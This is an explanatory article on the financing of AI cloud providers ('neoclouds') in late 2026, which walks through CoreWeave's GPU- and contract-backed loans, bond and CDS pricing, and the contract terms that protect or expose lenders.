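# Neocloud debt in late 2026: GPU-backed loans, rising borrowing costs and Elon Musk's warning of mass failures

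## What are neoclouds, and why do they borrow so much?

Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out computing power for artificial intelligence. They buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which AI models run, mostly from Nvidia and mostly with borrowed money. In October 2026 the price of their debt fell sharply. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that bonds of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, fell far enough to offer buyers a return of more than 15 percent a year. On October 25 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also rents out AI chips, wrote on X that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from elsewhere, and that more than 200 neoclouds could face "guppy-level death and consolidation". *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*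 (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported the post the next day. Even if Musk is right about lenders, he could be wrong about survival, because a company that cannot get a new loan may still operate for years on revenue from its existing contracts.

### Landlords, neoclouds, developers and hyperscalers

A single AI data center usually involves several companies. A landlord owns the land, the substation and the building. A comparison on veda.ng puts Applied Digital and Hut 8 in this group. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, installs and runs its own GPUs in the building. An AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, rents the GPUs to train its models and serve its users.

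The distinction between landlord and neocloud matters because neoclouds own little besides chips. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave operated 49 data centers and leased essentially all of them, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Its first self-built site was due later that year.

Hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta) do much the same work as neoclouds on a larger scale, but they also have other businesses. If demand for AI computing disappoints, Google still sells advertising, while a neocloud has no other business to fall back on. Musk made the same distinction between the two groups.

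Hyperscalers are also the neoclouds' best customers. *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (Wiesbach and Vickery, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Activant Capital, reports that Microsoft's spending on neoclouds had passed $60 billion by the end of 2025. Lenders like neoclouds to have customers like Microsoft. An earlier draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support large infrastructure loans on their own, whereas banks know how to value a long contract with Microsoft.

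### How the sector grew

Neoclouds grew large because of a GPU shortage. After ChatGPT set off a race to train larger models in 2023, the hyperscalers could not install GPUs fast enough, and the hourly rent for an H100, then Nvidia's best chip, rose to $8 or more. Nvidia set aside part of its supply for the neoclouds. Wiesbach and Vickery think it did this not only for the immediate sales but also to avoid depending on a few hyperscalers, which were designing their own chips and might one day stop buying Nvidia's. In mid-2023 Microsoft, short of GPUs itself, signed a multibillion-dollar deal with CoreWeave.

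From then on, the leading firms repeatedly got the newest chips early, used them to win multiyear contracts, borrowed against the contracts, and bought more chips. CoreWeave's revenue grew from $15.8 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. In November 2026, the company forecast revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for the year, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

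The market researcher Synergy put the sector's revenue at a little over $25 billion in 2025 and forecast nearly $400 billion by 2031. Fierce Network's *Everyone wants to be a neocloud now* reports those figures and says that Meta and SoftBank were considering the business, Google was setting up a neocloud with the investment firm Blackstone, and telephone companies in Indonesia and South Korea were building AI clouds for their home markets. The consultancy McKinsey counted more than 100 neoclouds in late 2025. Musk's figure of more than 200 is not unreasonable given how many companies are entering the business, though any count depends on whether it includes telephone companies with only a few racks of GPUs.

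### What one megawatt costs and earns

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. One megawatt would supply about 850 American homes, or keep some 420 of Nvidia's GB300 chips running along with their cooling. (A gigawatt, or GW, is a thousand megawatts.)

The September 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, or $41 million per megawatt: $11 million for the building, $2 million for power infrastructure and $28 million for computing equipment. The newsletter Clouded Judgement's *The Neocloud Boom* (2026) uses a round $50 million. The brokerage Bernstein put a megawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems at about $47 million in June 2026 and at $39.5 million in October, partly because it had changed its assumptions about memory chips. A change that large in four months suggests that these estimates are rough. 卜's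 *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reported the June figure, and 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reported the October one.

Part of the disagreement is about where to measure the power. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives $44 million per megawatt reaching the servers. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 million is per megawatt entering the whole site, which needs 1.2 megawatts for every one that reaches the servers. Measured Epoch AI's way, his figure is about $49 million.

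A neocloud that leases its building pays upfront only for the computing equipment, roughly $28 million. The landlord pays the other $13 million and recovers it through rent.

In May 2026, Clouded Judgement estimated that most neoclouds bring in $10 million to $12 million of revenue per megawatt each year. It got $11 million for CoreWeave by dividing the annual revenue rate the company expected at the end of 2026, about $18.5 billion, by the 1.7 gigawatts the company expected to be running.

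Later figures are a little lower. CoreWeave took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $14.6 billion a year at that rate. It had entered the quarter with 1.5 gigawatts running, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion*, so its annual revenue was about $9.8 million per megawatt. The equivalent figure a year earlier was just under $12 million, based on the revenue and capacity in CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). CoreWeave had switched on nearly 500 megawatts, a third of its total, in the three months to June 2026, and some of that was probably not yet earning full rent, so the drop of about a fifth may overstate any fall in prices.

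Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is a large exception. Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year for capacity that Clouded Judgement guesses is 500 megawatts, which works out to $30 million per megawatt. The guess may be well off, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so this price is a poor guide to what a neocloud can charge under a long contract.

### Who gets paid before the owners

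A neocloud has to pay for electricity, the building and the chips out of that roughly $11 million. Bernstein's June report put electricity at only $1.3 million a year per megawatt, even at a fairly high tariff, compared with $7.9 million for the wear and obsolescence of everything in the data center.

The yearly cost of the equipment depends heavily on the interest rate. In a rough calculation, a neocloud borrows the whole $28 million for its equipment and repays it in equal yearly payments over five years. Its yearly revenue is $11 million. Electricity costs $1 million a year and the building costs $1.7 million, which is the yearly cost of $13 million of construction under the assumptions Epoch AI uses for a hyperscaler. That leaves $8.3 million for loan payments, before staff and repairs. At 6 percent interest, the yearly payment is $6.6 million and the neocloud keeps $1.7 million. At 9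 percent, it keeps $1.1 million. At 15 percent, the payment is $8.4 million, slightly more than the money available.

The result does not represent any real company's accounts, because real loans do not cover the full cost of the equipment and a landlord borrowing at nearly 10 percent will want more rent than assumed here. But it does show why a few percentage points of interest can determine whether the business is viable.

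The calculation also leaves out whatever the chips earn after year five, when the owners would have to make much of their profit. In Epoch AI's own model, a hyperscaler pays about $8.5 million a year to own and run a megawatt. That cost rises to about $13 million, more than the megawatt earns, if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 million if it lasts seven. The one precedent is discouraging, since Wiesbach and Vickery report that the hourly rent for an H100 fell from about $8 in 2023 to around $2 in 2025.

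So far the owners have mostly waited for a profit. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*, used filings for the second quarter of 2026 to show that CoreWeave took in $2,575 million and had an operating loss of $49 million, before paying $640 million of interest. In the same quarter, Amazon's cloud division earned 39 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales. The comparison is a bit unfair to CoreWeave, because a company that is doubling in size pays for buildings and staff before the matching revenue arrives, and Amazon's cloud sells much more than GPU time. Even so, interest took a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue.

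### Why the cash leaves first

A neocloud signs a contract, orders chips, pays for them, waits for the building to have power, installs and tests everything, and only then starts to collect rent. The wait for power often causes delays. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon went to a Mississippi utility in April 2023 hoping for electricity within about twenty months, but transformers alone took forty-eight months. Such delays send customers to neoclouds, but they can also leave a neocloud paying interest on chips that earn nothing.

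At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.7 gigawatts of power and was running 1.5. At $28 million per megawatt, equipment for the remaining 2.2 gigawatts would cost around $60 billion, more than four times the company's expected revenue for the year, though it had presumably bought some of it already. MBI Deep Dives' *The Neocloud Trojan Horse* reported early in the year that CoreWeave planned to invest $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026. Nebius, a much smaller company, planned to invest $16 billion to $20 billion.

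CoreWeave has a large backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. It reached $132.5 billion by the end of September, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. CoreWeave can't pay Nvidia with revenue it hasn't earned, so it borrows against some of it to buy chips now. By the end of June, it had $35.6 billion of debt and $5.5 billion of cash.

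It mostly borrowed instead of selling more shares because debt was cheaper over the long term, according to Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, quotes Yang as adding that this stops being true once yields have risen far enough.

Global Data Center Hub distinguishes hyperscalers, which pay for data centers out of operating cash, from neoclouds, which use other people's money. Hyperscalers have recently begun to need outside money too. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined investment of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than the cash their operations bring in. If an AI data center stands half empty, these companies can pay interest out of their software, advertising or retail income, while a neocloud has to pay its lenders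 from the data center's own revenue.

### How to read the price of a loan

CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of notes due in 2031 with a coupon, or annual interest rate, of 9.75 percent. For every $100 of notes, it pays the holder $9.75 a year and owes the holder $100 in 2031. The coupon stays fixed, but investors trade the notes among themselves, and around October 20, 2026 the price fell to $79.25. Someone who buys at that price earns 12.3 percent a year from the coupon and gains another $20.75 if CoreWeave repays in full. Together, these made the yield, or total yearly return, about 16 percent. The yield rises when the price falls.

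The higher yield doesn't change what CoreWeave pays on the notes it has already sold, but it makes new borrowing more expensive. Hardly anyone will lend to the company at 9.75 percent while its old notes offer 16. On $1 billion of new notes, the difference is about $60 million a year in interest.

Investors who fear a default can buy a credit default swap (CDS), which works much like insurance. The buyer might pay $10 a year to protect $100 of debt. If the borrower defaults and the debt turns out to be worth $40, the seller pays the buyer the missing $60. The more likely a default looks, the higher the yearly price. In mid-October, the price of swaps on CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60 percent chance that the company would default within five years. That estimate depends on an assumption about how much creditors would get back.

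The 2031 notes are unsecured, so their holders have a general claim on the company but no first claim on any particular asset. A secured lender can seize specified property if the borrower stops paying. Secured loans to neoclouds often carry a floating rate, quoted as a margin over SOFR, the US overnight interest rate. "S+550" means SOFR plus 550 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If SOFR were 4 percent, the interest rate on an S+550 loan would be 9.5 percent.

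Rating agencies also sort debt into investment grade, which they think unlikely to default, and high yield, or "junk", which has to pay more. The average high-yield bond yielded 8.41 percent in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), so CoreWeave's notes were far out even among junk. A rating can belong to a single loan, however, and one company can have debt in both halves of the scale. CoreWeave does. Burns gives these terms and prices for the week of October 19 (a delayed draw term loan is one that the company agrees in advance and draws in stages as it installs GPUs):

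| CoreWeave debt | Security | Interest | Price per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.75 billion notes due 2031 | None | 9.75% fixed | $79.25 at the low |
| $2.6 billion delayed draw term loan due September 2031 | Secured | SOFR + 5.5 points | $97.75 to $98.75 |
| $3.1 billion delayed draw term loan due November 2031 | Secured | SOFR + 4.5 points | $99 to $99.50 |
| $8.5 billion delayed draw term loan due 2032, investment grade | Secured | SOFR + 2.25 points on about half, around 5.9% fixed on the rest | $98.50 to $99.50 |

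All four are debts of the same group, priced in the same bad week. Some of the gap arises because a floating-rate loan pays more when interest rates rise, so its price tends to fall less. That effect is too small to explain a gap of $20 per $100 of debt. Most of the rest probably reflects the GPUs and customer contracts that back the loans but not the notes.

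## How is a loan secured on GPUs and a customer's contract?

By the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had signed seven delayed draw term loans (DDTLs) secured on GPUs and customer contracts, numbered from DDTL 1.0 (July 2023) to DDTL 5.5 (August 2026). Outsiders can follow how the loans work fairly closely because CoreWeave files the agreements with the US securities regulator, though it blacks out customers' names and some of the schedules. DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion loan from May 2026, has most of the usual features.

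### The customer and the special-purpose borrower

The process starts when a customer signs a master services agreement, a contract to rent computing capacity for several years. Lenders want the contract to be take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity made available whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 loan finances equipment for two customers. The company did not name them but described both as large and below investment grade.

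CoreWeave signs the customer contract in its own name, then sets up a subsidiary to take out the loan. For the DDTL 5.0 loan, the subsidiary is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the parent transfers the customer contract to the subsidiary on the day the loan closes. The subsidiary then owns the GPUs, collects the rent and owes the debt. It is called a special-purpose borrower because it has no other business.

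Holding the GPUs and the customer's contract in a special-purpose borrower limits who else can claim them. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its landlords, suppliers and noteholders would all compete for its property. A special-purpose borrower has few creditors besides its lenders, and the loan terms keep the number small. For DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists limits on the borrower taking on more debt, paying dividends, selling assets, merging or doing business with its sister companies. Holders of CoreWeave's own notes have a claim on the parent, which owns shares in the borrower. Those shares are worth whatever remains after the borrower's lenders are repaid.

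In DDTL 5.0, two holding companies sit between CoreWeave and the borrower. The lower one, CW Financing DDTL V Holdco, pledges all its shares in the borrower to the lenders. After a default, the lenders could in principle take over the borrower with its GPUs, contracts and leases in place, instead of removing the servers and finding a buyer for them. CoreWeave must also keep full ownership of every company in the chain. Selling even a small stake in one would count as a change of control, which is an event of default.

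### What the lenders can seize

Besides the shares, the lenders have a first claim on nearly everything that the borrower and its subsidiaries own or later acquire, including their bank accounts. The agreement exempts property that the borrower cannot legally pledge, for example because a lease forbids it. But the exemption does not cover the customer contracts or any data center lease that CoreWeave has transferred to the borrower.

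The leases are an important part of the security because GPUs earn nothing without a building and electricity. DDTL 5.0 covers equipment at four sites. A lender that seized the servers but lost the right to occupy the buildings would have to install them elsewhere before they could serve customers.

### When the lenders pay out

Before each draw on DDTL 5.0, CoreWeave has to meet conditions for the equipment and for the data hall where the equipment will stand:

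- The borrower or one of its subsidiaries owns the equipment, or takes ownership at the moment of the draw. (There is a variant for certain tax arrangements.)
- The equipment has arrived at the data center or somewhere close by.
- The data hall has power, and the site has contracts for enough power to last the whole term of the customer's agreement.
- The required insurance is in force.

CoreWeave blacked out one further condition in the public copy.

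The power condition leaves much of the construction risk with the parent, CoreWeave. If a transformer arrives six months late, the lenders don't advance the money, while CoreWeave may already owe its suppliers for the servers. Suppliers provide some credit for this period. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave owed equipment manufacturers $4.7 billion under separate financing agreements.

CoreWeave also pays the lenders 0.5 percent a year on money they have promised but not yet paid out, which would be $15.5 million a year on an undrawn $3.1 billion. The drawing period for DDTL 5.0 was due to end on September 30, 2026. By then the borrower owed $2.75 billion, about $350 million less than the lenders had committed. The drawing period for DDTL 4.0 runs longer, to June 2027, but CoreWeave could draw only about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment was running stably, according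 to Converge Digest.

Lenders finance only part of the equipment's cost, a share called the advance rate. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) read all seven agreements for *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that each draw on DDTL 5.5 can be at most 70 percent of the capital spending it relates to. CoreWeave, the parent company, buys the GPUs and sells them to the borrower, but it can bill the borrower for only the same 70 percent. So if the GPUs cost $100 million, CoreWeave gets $70 million back and leaves $30 million in the project. If the project fails, that $30 million is lost before any of the lenders' money.

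### Where the customer's rent goes

Once the GPUs are running, the customer pays the borrower, not its parent, CoreWeave. The cash goes into accounts that the borrower normally operates but the lenders' agent can take over if things go wrong. In this kind of finance, the cash usually covers running costs such as electricity and rent first, then interest, then principal. Only the surplus can go to the parent.

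Under DDTL 5.0, the borrower can pass surplus cash to its parent, CoreWeave, only if it is not in default, has made every loan payment due and has enough in a reserve called the Liquidity Account. Part of the loan goes into that reserve at the start. DDTL 4.0 has a similar reserve that covers roughly the next three months of loan payments and operating costs. A customer who pays a few weeks late therefore shouldn't cause a missed loan payment.

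DDTL 5.0 also has a cash trap, which keeps surplus cash with the borrower if either side materially breaches either of two customer contracts and the breach gives someone the right to terminate. Suppose a project earns $2.5 million a month after running costs and owes its lenders $1.65 million. CoreWeave would normally receive the other $850,000. In a cash trap it receives nothing, even if the customer is still there and paying and the lenders are getting all their money. A parent that relies on surpluses from several projects to pay the interest on its own notes could therefore get into difficulty before any of its loans defaulted.

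The borrower must also pass an income test. The debt service coverage ratio divides a project's operating income over three months by the interest and principal due in those months. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) of May 18 gives the minimum for DDTL 5.0 as 1.35, starting with the first full month after the drawing period. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports the same minimum for DDTL 5.5. The minimum for DDTL 4.0 is 1.15, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) of March 31. A project exactly at 1.35 could lose 26 percent of its operating income and still make its loan payments, compared with 13 percent for a project at 1.15.

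The borrower can be in default if it misses a payment, fails that test or suffers certain setbacks in an important customer contract. DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0 also include cross-default terms, under which a default on certain other debts can put the borrower in default. The subsidiaries are therefore less separate than they appear on the organization chart.

### How quickly the lenders get their money back

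CoreWeave repays the newer loans monthly, which is called amortization, instead of in one sum at the end. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that payments run from November 2026 to May 2031 on DDTL 5.0 and from February 2027 to July 2031 on DDTL 5.5, or about four and a half years each. CoreWeave's accounting assumes that the same kind of equipment lasts six years. If that is right, the owners have about a year and a half of revenue after the loan is repaid. If the equipment stops earning after four and a half years, the lenders will still have been repaid, but the owners will lose the year and a half in which they expected to do best.

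Under two of the older loans, DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, CoreWeave instead has to pay enough each quarter to keep the cash it still expects from the contracts at 1.4 times the remaining loan payments. (A separate limit ties the loan to the depreciated cost of the GPUs, and CoreWeave has to make whichever payment is larger.) Suppose CoreWeave expects another $140 million from the contracts, which supports $100 million of remaining loan payments. If customers pay $20 million over the next quarter and nobody signs a new contract, the remaining $120 million supports only about $86 million, so CoreWeave has to pay lenders about $14 million of the $20 million. CoreWeave repaid $1.85 billion of DDTL 2.0 this way in the first half of 2026, more than a third of the balance at the start of the year.

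A customer might also ask for a lower price partway through its contract. For certain contracts, a September 2025 clause in DDTL 2.1 lets CoreWeave agree to the cut, but its loan payments must stay at least as high as before unless the DDTL 2.1 lenders consent to a reduction. CoreWeave then has to cover the difference with other money.

CoreWeave also has to pay extra if it refinances DDTL 5.0 early. In the first year it owes a make-whole payment, which compensates the lenders more fully than the later premiums of 2 percent in the second year and 1 percent in the third. If borrowing costs fall again in 2027, CoreWeave would therefore have to pay to replace this loan with a cheaper one.

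### Recourse to the parent

If a project's own cash falls short, lenders with recourse can claim repayment from the borrower's parent company. The DDTL 5.0 lenders have full recourse to CoreWeave, the parent, because it unconditionally guarantees all of the borrower's obligations. If the GPUs and contracts left the lenders $500 million short, they could claim that amount from CoreWeave, but would probably have to share CoreWeave's remaining assets with its other creditors.

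DDTL 4.0 is a non-recourse loan. CoreWeave's guarantee covers only specified "bad acts", which in such loans typically means acts such as fraud or diverting the borrower's cash. If the customer stopped paying and the GPUs were worth little, CoreWeave would lose the money it had put into the project and the future surpluses. The lenders would bear the rest of the loss and could not claim CoreWeave's other assets.

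CoreWeave guarantees six of the seven loans at least in part, but its guarantee of DDTL 4.0 covers only the bad acts. DDTL 3.0 has two special-purpose borrowers, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave's guarantee covers only one of them.

### CoreWeave's seven loans compared

Borrowers pay upfront fees as well as interest, so a loan's margin understates its cost. The effective rate includes both, spreading the fees over the life of the loan. On DDTL 4.0, CoreWeave recorded $142 million of financing costs, or 1.7 percent of the $8.5 billion loan. The average dollar stays borrowed for about 3.1 years, so the fees add roughly half a percentage point a year. CoreWeave advertised a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent on part of the loan, but its accounts show an effective rate of 7 percent on the whole loan.

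For the two oldest loans, the table gives what CoreWeave still owed at the end of September 2026 instead of the original size. Cape Fear Advisors reads the seven loans as financing 60 to 90 percent of the equipment's cost, and the table includes this share, called the advance rate, for three of them.

| Loan | Date | Size | Margin over SOFR | Effective rate | Advance rate | Recourse to CoreWeave | Customers |
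|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | $1.1 billion still owed | — | 15% | — | Yes | — |
| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | $2.8 billion still owed | Up to 13 points | 11% | 60% or 90% | Yes | — |
| DDTL 2.1 | Third quarter of 2025 | $3.0 billion | 4.25 points | 9% | — | Yes | — |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6 billion | 4 points | 9% | — | For one of two borrowers | OpenAI |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points on about half, fixed rate on the rest | 7% | 90% | Only for "bad acts" | Meta |
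| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.5 points | 9% | — | Yes | Two large customers below investment grade |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.5 points | 11% | 70% | Yes | A mix of AI, financial and technology companies |

The date for DDTL 2.0 comes from the credit agreement listed by BamSEC, a library of company filings. CoreWeave (2025) announced the terms of DDTL 2.1 with its third-quarter 2025 results. The company gave the terms of DDTL 3.0 when that loan closed.

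The table shows an 11 percent effective rate on DDTL 5.5, which is higher than the 9 to 10 percent on CoreWeave's unsecured senior notes even though DDTL 5.5 is secured and guaranteed. An effective rate mostly reflects the terms on the day of borrowing, and CoreWeave sold those notes before the October sell-off. Fees probably explain some of the difference too, because CoreWeave spreads them over fewer years when it repays a loan quickly.

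### Why the loan behind Meta's contract is the cheapest

DDTL 4.0 has the lowest rate of the seven, although its lenders gave up most of their rights against CoreWeave. They also accepted the highest advance rate and a smaller margin of safety in the income test than the lenders to DDTL 5.0 and 5.5. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* reports ratings of A3 from Moody's and A (low) from DBRS, and describes the loan as the first investment-grade financing secured on this kind of equipment and a customer contract.

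The reason is Meta, whose contracts behind the loan are worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the amount borrowed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). That money also has to cover electricity, buildings and interest, so the margin is smaller than it looks, but Meta can pay from its large advertising business. The contract lasts as long as the loan, so if CoreWeave keeps the machines running and Meta honors the contract, the lenders hardly need to care what a used GPU is worth in 2031. A guarantee from CoreWeave would add little, because if Meta stopped paying for AI computing, CoreWeave would usually be in serious trouble too.

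A loan backed by a single customer's contract is not necessarily cheap. DDTL 3.0 relies on a contract with OpenAI, which had no public credit rating, and costs 1.75 points more over SOFR than the floating-rate part of DDTL 4.0. DDTL 5.0 came only seven weeks after DDTL 4.0 and costs 2.25 points more than that same floating-rate part, so CoreWeave's full guarantee of the loan evidently did not make up for the weaker customers. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm involved, lists DDTL 5.0's ratings as Ba2 from Moody's, which is five steps below A3, and BB+ from Fitch.

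CoreWeave's DDTL 2.0 loan has an investment-grade part, for which lenders finance 90 percent of the equipment, and a part below investment grade, for which they finance 60 percent and charge 13 percentage points over SOFR. Which part a contract belongs to presumably depends on the customer. If so, CoreWeave could borrow through the same subsidiary on very different terms depending on who was renting the GPUs.

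Cape Fear Advisors points out that timing also matters. DDTL 1.0 dates from 2023, when hardly anybody had lent against GPUs and lenders had no record of how such loans performed. The drop from 15 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2025 therefore probably partly reflects lenders becoming more comfortable with GPU-backed loans. DDTL 4.0 also has features that would make any loan safer. CoreWeave must hedge at least 95 percent of the floating-rate borrowing once the drawing period has ended, so that a rise in SOFR won't reduce the cash available for repayments, and it must hedge part of its power costs. But these features seem unlikely to have produced an A3 rating without Meta.

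Lenders also consider a contract's length. In the loans before DDTL 5.5, the customers' contracts lasted at least until the debt was due. The contracts behind DDTL 5.5 average about three years, while the loan runs for about five. When a contract ends, CoreWeave can renew it or rent the GPUs to another customer, subject to criteria in the loan agreement. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. The lenders accepted the risk, but they charged a full percentage point more than on DDTL 5.0.

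*The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) treats the extra percentage point of margin on DDTL 5.5 as the market's first visible price for the value left in GPUs after a contract ends. DDTL 5.5 had the same ratings as DDTL 5.0, a slightly shorter life and a wider mix of customers, so the article argues that only its shorter customer contracts could explain the higher margin. This is plausible, but the two loans were three months apart, and lenders may have become warier of the whole sector in between. A wide mix of unnamed customers could also be weaker than two large ones. One point is therefore a reasonable first guess at what lenders charge for the risk that customers won't renew.

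### What $100 million of GPUs costs to finance

Suppose a neocloud buys GPUs for $100 million, borrows 70 percent of the price and repays the loan in 54 equal monthly payments. For a loan L at a monthly interest rate r, each payment is L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−54). At 11 percent a year, r is 0.11 ÷ 12 and the monthly payment on $70 million is $1.65 million. Actual payments may not be equal, and CoreWeave leaves the repayment percentages out of the agreements it files.

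The last column of the table shows how much a lender would lend if it required income of 1.35 times the loan payments. In the earlier one-megawatt example, equipment costing $28 million brought in $8.3 million a year after the costs of electricity and the building. At that rate, GPUs costing $100 million bring in about $2.47 million a month, before the costs of staff and repairs.

| Interest rate | Monthly payment on $70 million | Total interest | Largest loan at 1.35 times cover |
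|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1.51 million | $11.8 million | $85 million |
| 11% | $1.65 million | $19.1 million | $78 million |
| 15% | $1.79 million | $26.7 million | $72 million |

Raising the interest rate from 7 to 15 percent increases the monthly payment by only 18 percent, because the neocloud repays the loan quickly. Even with no interest, it would owe $1.30 million a month in principal. On a 30-year mortgage, where most of the early payments are interest, the same change would raise the payment by 90 percent.

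Fast repayment also limits how much lenders are still owed when a customer's contract ends. After 36 payments at 11 percent, the neocloud still owes $27 million, or 39 percent of the loan. DDTL 5.5 could be in roughly this position when its average contract expires, and the borrower would then need to rent out the GPUs again or sell them.

The advance rate makes a much bigger difference at the start. On $100 million of equipment, the neocloud has to put up $10 million of its own money at a 90 percent advance rate, as on DDTL 4.0, $30 million at 70 percent and $40 million at 60 percent. CoreWeave's unbuilt capacity needs roughly $60 billion of equipment. The parent company would have to put up $6 billion of that at 90 percent and $18 billion at 70 percent, compared with $5.5 billion of cash at the end of June.

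When interest rates rise, a neocloud can borrow less against the same contract, so the advance rate also falls. A $90 million loan at 11 percent would require payments of $2.12 million a month, which income of $2.47 million would cover only 1.17 times. That would just satisfy a lender who requires 1.15, as on DDTL 4.0, but not one who requires 1.35. A neocloud without a customer like Meta therefore tends to get a smaller loan as well as a more expensive one.

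If the parent raises the other $30 million by selling unsecured notes at 16 percent, the yield on CoreWeave's in October, the interest comes to $400,000 a month. That is about half of the $820,000 or so that the GPUs earn each month above the payment on the 11 percent loan, and the company would still have to pay its staff and repay the notes. CoreWeave relied heavily on borrowing by the parent company itself in 2026. Its debt grew by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only about $8 billion of this was in the special-purpose borrowers. Another $14.5 billion was unsecured senior and convertible notes sold by the parent.

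## What is that security worth if the customer leaves?

If the customer behind a GPU loan leaves early, the lenders depend on what the GPUs can earn from another customer or what a buyer will pay for them.

### What take-or-pay covers

CoreWeave describes 98 percent of its revenue as committed take-or-pay, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an article about the company's Meta-backed loans. Take-or-pay customers must pay for available GPUs even if they don't use them, but GPUs in a building without power earn nothing because the neocloud hasn't made them available.

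CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, from May 2025, and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, are both public. Each sets general terms, but the customer buys computing through separate order forms, which override those terms wherever the two conflict. The order form behind a particular loan could therefore give the customer more or fewer ways to leave than the general terms do.

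If an outage is outside CoreWeave's control, OpenAI doesn't pay for the services it doesn't receive, and its payments resume only when CoreWeave has fully restored the service. Meta gets the same relief, but only after the outage has lasted for a minimum period, the length of which CoreWeave redacted.

A customer can accept stricter terms than these. Cape Fear Advisors describes a lease under which SpaceX rents GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo, and reportedly must pay even if the equipment fails. Apollo's investors depend on SpaceX's ability to pay, whereas CoreWeave's lenders depend on both the customer's ability to pay and CoreWeave keeping the machines running.

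Bond and loan yields give a rough price for that extra risk. In November 2026, CoreWeave told investors that its next loan, which a Meta contract will reportedly back, should yield 7 to 7.5 percent. That is 1.15 to 1.65 points more than the 5.85 percent Meta pays on its own five-year notes. Part of the gap probably exists because the loan is harder to trade, so lenders seem to see little risk that CoreWeave will fail to deliver.

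### Leaving because of a delay

Force majeure is an event outside a company's control that excuses it from performing a contract. The OpenAI agreement lists war, pandemics, government restrictions and electrical outages, among others. If such an event stops CoreWeave from providing a service, CoreWeave isn't liable. But if the problem lasts 30 consecutive days, OpenAI can cancel the affected order form and recover any unused prepayment. Meta has a similar right, though CoreWeave redacted how long the problem must last, and its agreement lists regional power shortages among the qualifying events.

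Thirty days is short when a transformer can take four years to arrive. But a slow utility wouldn't necessarily count as force majeure under the OpenAI agreement, which requires an unforeseeable event that CoreWeave couldn't reasonably get around. By 2026, nobody building data centers could call a late power connection unforeseeable. CoreWeave would then probably be in breach of contract for delivering late, and OpenAI could end the contract for that breach instead, after giving CoreWeave notice and time to fix the problem.

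CoreWeave's lenders lend only once the data hall has power, so they should worry more about a long outage afterward than about a late opening. Investors who finance the building are in a worse position because they put up money years before the customer has anything to rent.

Some of those investors have started refusing deals. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in financing data centers. All of them thought raising money had become noticeably harder within a few months. A hedge fund said it had turned down a data center deal because the contract let a party leave after a delay of more than three months. A partner at a large law firm had seen deals that let the computing customer leave after 180 days. Neither named the projects, so it's hard to know how common such terms are.

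### Oracle's notice in New Mexico

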